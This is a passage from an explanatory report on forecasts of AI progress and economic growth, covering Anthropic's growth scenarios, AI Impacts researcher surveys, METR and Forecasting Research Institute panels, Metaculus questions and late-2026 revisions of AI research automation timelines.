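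They also explicitly decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so a person could accept both their baseline and Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of an explosion.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues built their model to show what different beliefs about AI imply for output. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The growth rates in the table come from Inc. Russia's report on the study. The other figures come from the study itself or from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, where readers can try their own assumptions.

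| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances that AI performs | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on each instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

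The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's view. The extreme one far exceeds most economists' forecasts, even though AI performs only 30% of all work in it, or nearly half of office and professional work. Its 15% growth depends on several inputs rising steeply at the same time, and two of them have ceilings. The share of work that AI can affect cannot exceed the 62% that is cognitive, and the share of that work AI performs cannot exceed 100%. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios at 2030, largely because they leave out robots.

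The extreme scenario also needs a great deal of new capital very quickly. It assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the rental price of capital, which is more growth than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. The justification given is that most of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and which takes only a year or two to build.

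Research contributes little in all three scenarios. The model sets research's share of output in advance, so when AI makes the economy 32% larger, research effort also rises by 32%. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but in 2030 the stock is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. In the explosion models, by contrast, AI labour does research directly and can multiply research effort many times over. Korinek helped write both kinds of model, and Jones co-wrote this one as well as the early work on AI-driven singularities, so the difference reflects modelling choices more than rival schools of thought. Korinek and colleagues accept that their figure is probably a lower bound, and more than one of their reviewers also thought the model might underestimate AI's effect on technological progress.

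Public discussion has not always made the scenarios' status clear. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, speaking at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in October 2026. That figure comes from the extreme scenario, which some reviewers thought was better read as a thought experiment.

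### How quickly companies adopt AI

These calculations multiply capability by adoption, so adoption matters as much as capability. Korinek told Michigan Public that AI will have no economic impact "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it".

In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues cite. Most of those firms used it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues therefore estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of tasks and performed 10% of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. That share has to grow about threefold by 2030 to reach the modest scenario, ninefold for the substantial one and more than twentyfold for the extreme one.

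Past technologies mostly spread more slowly than that. People have adopted AI chatbots unusually fast, but a worker can start using a chatbot without waiting for the employer to reorganise. Replacing whole tasks usually requires changes to procedures, contracts and legal responsibility. Forecasters who expect very fast growth assume, in effect, that AI able to do the work will also be able to manage its own introduction. There is little evidence for or against this assumption.

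### What output statistics capture

Even a real gain can be hard to see in output statistics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much the building of data centres, one of the largest peacetime investment expansions in US history, had raised American output. He put the increase at only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported and imports do not count towards US output. Adding the effect of the boom in share prices brought the total to about 0.6%. Furman thinks that AI has also begun to raise productivity, separately from these effects of spending, but he calls the signs debatable and not large.

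The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that official figures can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting the huge capital outlays, and understate its wider benefits to productivity. For example, companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense, although the model is an asset they go on using. Output figures also largely exclude unpaid uses of AI at home. Moll and Imas add that output may not capture all of AI's benefits to people's welfare.

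Some of the disagreement about growth is therefore about what to measure. If AI gave everyone an excellent free doctor, people would be much better off, but recorded spending on medical advice might fall. So a forecast of 5% growth in output is compatible with a much larger change in how people live.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, looked for signs that would appear in economic data before a singularity. He reasoned that a singularity requires fast-improving information technology to replace other inputs easily. If it does, information goods should take a rising share of spending even as they get cheaper, the opposite of what happens with weak links. Capital's share of income should also rise, computers and software should make up more of the capital stock, and productivity growth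 should speed up.

Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that no singularity was near. Capital's share of income had been rising, as the theory requires, but too slowly to suggest one for many decades.

Nordhaus's data end before the current AI boom, and newer figures allow only a partial update. The data-centre expansion fits the prediction that information technology will make up more of the capital stock. If Furman is right, productivity growth has not clearly sped up. Labour's share of income would be a useful indicator, because it falls by 15 percentage points by 2030 in Anthropic's extreme scenario and by less than one point in the modest scenario.

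Korinek and colleagues' scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Today's data would therefore be expected to show weak effects whether AI turns out to matter about as much as the internet did or is at the start of a much faster transformation.

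## Surveys of AI researchers

Any growth forecast depends heavily on when highly capable AI arrives. The research project AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about this in surveys led by Katja Grace, first in 2016 and again in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The questions stayed almost identical, so changes in the answers mostly reflect changes in opinion. The surveys also ask what would happen after human-level AI arrives.

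### How the surveys work

Grace's team invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, so it doesn't have to judge who counts as an expert. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the team's 2016 survey of authors from the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML machine learning conferences received 352 responses. In 2022 the team invited a random half of the previous year's authors at those conferences, and 17% took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey, which added three more conferences and a journal. The team reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

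Before sending most of the 2023 invitations, the survey team tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered one pilot group $50, or the same amount for charity, and offered another group nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about AI's risks.

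Each participant answers a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey also received 774 usable answers about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

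Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They average the curves, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The date when the combined curve reaches 50% can differ from the median respondent's own date. Suppose one researcher sees an even chance of HLMI within 10 years and another within 100, and each thinks the chance is the same in every year until it happens. The average of their curves reaches 50% after about 26 years. Grace and colleagues enter "never" as 100 million years, so those answers also count toward the average. If a tenth of respondents said "never", everyone else's curves would have to average 56% before the combined curve reached 50%. *Reanalyzing the 2023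 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis, whose open-source code lets others try different methods on the same data.

### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a figure of 19,874 invitations and a response rate of 10%. The team analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

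| Round | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of FAOL by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the next fourteen months. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024.

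The wider range of venues does not seem to explain the jump in 2023, since respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar views to the full sample. The 2023 average has a smaller margin of error than the 2022 one because more people answered, not because researchers agreed more. Individual forecasts still ranged from a few years to more than a century.

The recent dates look less novel beside older surveys. Müller and Bostrom surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) a median estimate of an even chance of human-level AI by about 2040–2050. But some participants came from conferences on general AI, and those groups gave the earliest dates. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues again contacted some respondents to the survey conducted in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that this group's combined date had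 moved from 2062 to 2076, although the wording of the question had also changed slightly. New respondents gave 2060.

### How the question changes the answer

Half of the respondents give the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half give the probability that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the 2023 survey, the first group's combined forecast reached 50% in 2040 and the second group's in 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two. One possible reason for the difference is that the first question asks when the chance will reach 90%, which encourages people to accept that HLMI will come, while the second lets doubters give three low probabilities.

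This gap is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The change still appears to be real, because both rounds used the same mixture of questions. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Whether the question asks about tasks or occupations matters much more. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents have consistently put it more than half a century later.

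*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round, also describes a third kind of question. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. If someone joined ten years ago and thinks the field has covered 40% of the distance, their estimate implies another 15 years at the same pace. The table compares the 2023 results for all these questions.

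| Question in 2023 | Years until human-level AI |
|---|---|
| HLMI, naming a year for each probability | 17 |
| Extrapolating past progress in the respondent's field | 19 |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 24 |
| HLMI, giving a probability for each year | 34 |
| FAOL, both versions combined | 93 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular difficult job probably makes full automation seem further away. The two wordings may also lead respondents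 to imagine different kinds of AI, one that performs separate tasks and one that does a whole job.

The HLMI dates are closer to those from other groups of forecasters, but this agreement does not make them accurate. Both 2047 and 2116 are correct citations of the 2023 survey. The trend is more reliable than either date, because both moved substantially earlier in each of the last two rounds.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

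According to the AI Impacts wiki, each participant also answers one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One question presents an argument similar to Good's, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance (41–60%) of being broadly correct.

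The other two questions assume that HLMI exists and ask about the years that follow. The table gives the median answers in 2023.

| Event | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The answers are reasonably consistent, although they came from different people. A smooth curve through the 20% and 80% in the first row passes through about 40% at five years, just below the "even chance" that other participants gave the argument about a five-year feedback loop. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but did not expect one.

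Only the last of these medians has changed since 2016, rising from 50% to 60%. Researchers now expect HLMI much sooner, but their views on how suddenly things would change afterwards have stayed about the same. They may have learned little from rapid progress in AI about what comes after HLMI. The medians are also round numbers on questions that few respondents had studied, so they might not reflect a modest change of opinion.

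The survey measures takeoff from HLMI, a much later starting point than most takeoff models use. Davidson's takeoff ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks, whereas HLMI also requires machines that do physical work more cheaply than people. If AI automates its own research first, as Davidson expected, it could be far beyond human level at most intellectual work before HLMI arrives. AI that is vastly better at all professions would then probably follow HLMI quickly. The 10% answer suggests that most respondents do not expect this sequence, but it is not their forecast for the takeoffs that the modellers describe.

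Most respondents reported that progress had sped up during their careers. In 2023, 60% said their field had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. The answers were similar in 2016 and 2022.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would progress from assisting researchers to developing AI on its own, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies.

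### The record on milestones

The surveys also cover narrower tasks, some with forecast dates soon enough to check. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, within a year, build a system to do it. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The tasks they expected to be feasible earliest included building a payment website from scratch and fine-tuning an open language model without human help, both by 2028.

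The forecast date for fine-tuning already looks a little too late. By August 2026, Anthropic rated Claude as leading about a quarter of the company's research work from brief instructions, and much of that work is presumably harder than improving an existing model's score on a chosen benchmark.

The error may have been much larger for mathematics. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. The December 2024 respondents expected such a solution in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, which could take several years. If the proof is correct and the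 AI needed no human input beyond the problem itself, the milestone arrived about 28 years earlier than forecast.

A 50% date implies an even chance that the event happens earlier, so an error of 28 years does not by itself prove the forecast was bad. But a forecast that reaches 50% after 30 years, with the same chance each year, implies only about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. The combined forecast probably gave a somewhat higher chance, because some respondents will have expected a solution soon. A solution that early would still have surprised most respondents.

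Todd picked this milestone because the result was so striking, so this one case is a poor basis for judging the whole survey. A fair score would need outcomes for every task, including physical ones such as folding laundry and wiring a house. Some earlier forecasts seem to have been too optimistic. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 round, and later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them.

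Part of that shift comes from the survey method. Respondents say how many years away each task is, and the team kept old tasks in the survey even when AI might already have done them. The combined curve therefore can't put a milestone in the past, so if AI had learned to do a task in 2021, the 2023 forecast would still have dated it to 2023 or later.

Near-term forecasts also moved much less than distant ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 tasks came forward by an average of one year, compared with 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL. This is partly because a date only a few years away cannot move much earlier. But a change of 48 years also suggests that respondents had little to base their most distant forecasts on.

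### Whether the sample is representative

Most invited researchers do not respond, and those who do may hold different views from those who don't. Critics mainly suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to take part. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation does not mention risk and that 95% of people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages. The median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% both among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and among all respondents.

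That last check is good evidence about the answers on risk, but it does not test the forecast dates. A comparison of 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents is more useful for the dates. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher, and respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others. A fully representative sample would therefore give an earlier date, though probably by less than a year.

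The largest difference was that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the latest round probably under-represents the leading AI companies, whose staff have published less and less at the venues the team samples from. If Field and colleagues' interviews are typical, these missing researchers take explosive growth more seriously than the academics who answer. They know more about unreleased systems, but they also have careers and often money invested in the technology's success.

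The field itself may be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential, since people who doubt it are less likely to choose the career. A higher response rate would not correct this bias.

### Whether researchers can forecast

Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might forecast poorly. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and that specialists in other subjects have often predicted poorly. In 2023 the team discarded answers from 206 people who had given an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Those answers made up about 3% of the forecasts, so excluding them could not have changed the results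 much.

Grace and colleagues reply that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging helps when errors cancel out, but not when the wording of a question biases everybody in the same direction, or when nearly everybody misses the same development, as seems to have happened in mathematics. In her *FAQ*, Grace adds that governments already have to act on somebody's guesses about AI, and that a large group of fairly well-informed people is a better source than whoever is making the decision. She would prefer trustworthy quantitative models where they exist. But the takeoff models also rely on expert guesses for many of their most important inputs, so they are not clearly an improvement.

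### Twenty-one months from survey to publication

The latest answers were already old when they were published, because the team had collected them in December 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code and before most of the progress that METR and Epoch AI have since measured. The previous round's results came out within three months, in the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. If the forecast date for HLMI had kept moving as fast as it did between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, it would have reached about 2034 by October 2026. At the faster average pace since the 2022 round, it would have reached about 2028, although three rounds are very little data to extrapolate from.

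Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a small poll that is more recent but much rougher. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. About 22% said that artificial general intelligence already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. To count as general, AI only had to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than HLMI. Asked about AI that can help build better versions of itself with little human involvement, 26% thought it already existed and 21% expected it within two years.

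## Forecasting panels, superforecasters and prediction platforms

The AI Impacts surveys draw a new sample of researchers each time, so nobody can check whether a particular respondent tends to be right. Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly and decide in advance what would count as a yes, so the organisers can score each forecast once the outcome is known. Many panels also ask participants to explain their reasoning and compare specialists with people who have good forecasting records.

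The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters have no reason to exaggerate under this rule, because a person who believes the chance is 70% can expect the best score by saying so.

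According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), superforecasters earned the label either by ranking in the top 2% during a year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or by forecasting very accurately on the public site Good Judgment Open.

### METR's pilot study of acceleration

*Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (METR, 2025) reports a small pilot study in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 10 superforecasters and 8 experts directly about takeoff. The experts had either done technical research in AI or forecast its progress, and METR warns that they do not represent AI specialists in general.

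Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, for example, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year. METR calls this a threefold acceleration because each year would bring three years of progress at the earlier rate.

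Effective compute here includes both larger training runs and better algorithms. METR defines growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which the earlier model's developers would have had to increase computing power to match the later model with their own algorithms, given about three months to adapt. Because no benchmark works for models of very different ability, a hypothetical panel of experts would use the models' economic value to judge whether they were equally good.

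A threefold acceleration would not have to be self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, since a surge of investment in chips could in principle produce it. If hardware and software had contributed equally to past progress and hardware kept its old pace, software would have to improve five times as fast as before. A self-sustaining acceleration that began in 2028 would probably come too late to count, since the two-year period has to end before 2029.

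| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

METR concludes that AI's performance on month-long projects would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. But nearly all of the movement came from the superforecasters, while the experts' median barely changed. With eight experts, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth answers, so it could move a lot if one or two people changed their minds.

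Neither the experts nor the superforecasters thought they would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research engineering tasks, because many participants already expected that by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

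These conditional forecasts do not directly measure the effects of automated research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the general problem that people ask what is likely if an event happens when they want to know what the event would cause. If AI could do month-long projects by 2027, that would also be a sign that investment and algorithms had advanced quickly, and forecasters might raise their estimates for that reason alone.

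Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about how acceleration would affect society. The extreme events included world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Both groups thought such events more likely after a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, and raised their estimates by similar proportions, but the superforecasters' estimates stayed far lower because they had started so low. (Tripling a 0.4% risk gives 1.2%, while tripling an 18% risk gives 54%.) Experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

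### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs the much larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) gives the results of LEAP's eighth round, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

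FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

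The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will happen and, assuming it does, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Reports that experts expect AGI by 2050 leave out the 80% probability. Including it lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 to roughly 40%, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The date could also be later because most panellists have to agree that AGI exists, and they may be slow to recognise it.

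The panel's date for AGI is later than 2042, the date AI researchers gave for HLMI in December 2024, even though HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human workers. The definition of AGI is stricter in one respect, since the system has to outperform very good professionals. But who answered and how FRI asked the question probably explain as much of the difference as the stricter definition does.

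LEAP also asks about results that will be known soon. One question was about METR's time horizons at 80% reliability, which are shorter than the usual ones at 50%. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the round began.

| Median forecast, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

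On 8 May, 18 days into the round, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth that panellists expected by the end of the year had therefore already occurred.

The experts' two medians also fit together poorly. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. Reaching 8 hours only in 2030 implies that each further doubling takes roughly two and a half to three years. Medians from separate questions need not match exactly, but these imply a sharp slowdown that recent data gave little reason to expect. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, with doublings every 10 to 20 months.

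In an earlier LEAP round on AI research, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts tended to predict more progress where the two groups differed.

That round also asked about data centre capacity, an important input to AI progress. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That is about 17% a year, far slower than the recent growth of AI computing power. AI could still get more computing power from better chips and a larger share of each data centre, but the forecast does not suggest explosive growth in hardware.

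### How opinions change on a repeated question

FRI can separate changes of opinion from changes in who answers because it repeats questions. In the first round, held in summer 2025, panellists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. FRI asked again nine months later and compared the answers of people who took part both times.

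Experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The panel moved slowly towards predicting larger effects during months when measured AI abilities grew very fast.

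### The persuasion tournament and its record on AI

FRI's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, put much more weight on argument. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and most of the others were specialists in particular risks. Participants first made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams. FRI rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. Months of discussion did little to narrow the disagreement between the two groups about the danger from AI.

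One of the tournament's questions was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (If Anyone Builds It). That forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, almost the worst possible. AI specialists gave a higher but still small probability.

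A single miss is weak evidence, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. The example also comes from If Anyone Builds It, a site that campaigns against building superintelligence and so has a reason to pick a striking case. But the forecast erred in the same direction as LEAP's forecasts of time horizons, which look too low, and the AI researchers' forecasts for mathematics. Errors in AI forecasts tend to be correlated, because one unexpected advance can affect many forecasts.

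People who follow AI full-time have also underestimated its progress. A METR researcher published forecasts in January 2026 and found within weeks that those for software engineering were much too conservative, as Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes.

Forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks without underestimating AI's effects, however. Naam points out that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score. Forecasting questions have a similar bias because they need clear outcomes. AI Digest tried to cover both benchmarks and effects in a survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines. About half of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest were about outcomes such as revenue, public opinion and cyberattacks.

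### Whether forecasting skill extends to takeoff

Superforecasters' advantage is well established for events within about a year. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. LEAP's median date for AGI is about 24 years away, nearly 30 times as far as the study's 300-day horizon.

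Forecasting accuracy depends on the kind of question as well as how far ahead the event is. Someone forecasting an election can start from how often similar candidates have won, then learn from the result. No economy has automated its own research, so takeoff forecasters have no comparable record to start from. Past growth rates would give a low probability of takeoff, while models with strong feedback give a high one, and a good record on elections is little help in choosing between them.

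Superforecasters may still be better than specialists at noticing how often confident predictions fail. In METR's pilot, their scepticism about extreme events could reflect that skill or come from applying ordinary rates of change to an unusual technology. Scores on short-term questions cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

AI forecasters also have difficulty with conditional questions. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time in September 2026, and FRI's analysis in July suggested AI had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. But AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested it about a year earlier, according to Astral Codex Ten. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, the kind METR used to study takeoff.

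### Metaculus's two questions about general AI

Metaculus, the platform that runs the cup, lets anyone submit forecasts and continually combines them. Its two best-known questions about general AI have much more specific conditions than LEAP's questions do.

To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a conversational test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour test in which judges try to expose it as a machine, score highly on exam and programming benchmarks, and assemble a complicated model car with suitable robotic equipment.

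Metaculus forecasters expect the weaker system to arrive before the stronger one, and both to arrive before 2050, LEAP's median year. According to a 2025 review by 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters in 2020 thought general AI was about 50 years away, so the expected wait has shrunk by more than half.

Such specific conditions make the outcome easier to judge but can distort the date. AI might be able to do most office work and still be unable to build the model car. The weaker milestone might be delayed until somebody tests a leading system on an old Atari game, which few laboratories now have a reason to do. Neither question requires AI to outperform professionals in every occupation, which helps explain why both dates are earlier than LEAP's. Metaculus's participants also decide for themselves whether to forecast, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to take part.

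### Individual revisions in November 2026

Several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier within days of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast. Lifland's median date for an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029 and now also expected it in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

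Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls Christiano's six-month timeline an outlier and reports that even people in the AI safety community mostly think such extreme risks are a few years away.

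METR's estimate surprised many of these forecasters. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to thezvi.

To update their forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In these, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, or later if the speed-up also had to be as low as 1.2 in May. With so few simulations left, the result depends on unusual combinations of inputs. The surprise could also mean that the model is wrong. They considered several explanations but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and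 mid-2028.

Not everyone changed their forecast as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. He thought some people were overreacting and others should have changed their views months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. He points out that METR studied progress towards automating AI research, whereas sceptics mainly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. That step may require data from fields outside AI, on which METR's report has no evidence. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration.

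OpenAI's results also give reason for caution. Using a measure similar to METR's, its researchers found only a small increase in the pace of progress of their own models, according to Mother Jones, although staff found AI assistance very valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic may differ, or one measurement may be misleading, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which.

These individual forecasts don't show that experts in general have moved to 2027. People who change their forecasts dramatically attract more attention than people who hardly change them, and a panel includes both. LEAP's median of 2050 comes from the spring, six months before METR's report, so it doesn't reflect the panel's reaction to that report. The two dates also describe different events, since AI could replace the staff of an AI laboratory well before it outperformed the best lawyers, accountants and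 managers at their jobs.

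## What economists and AI specialists expect for the economy

Karger and colleagues asked about both AI progress and its economic effects in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The participants were 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and economists and AI specialists earned $100 an hour.

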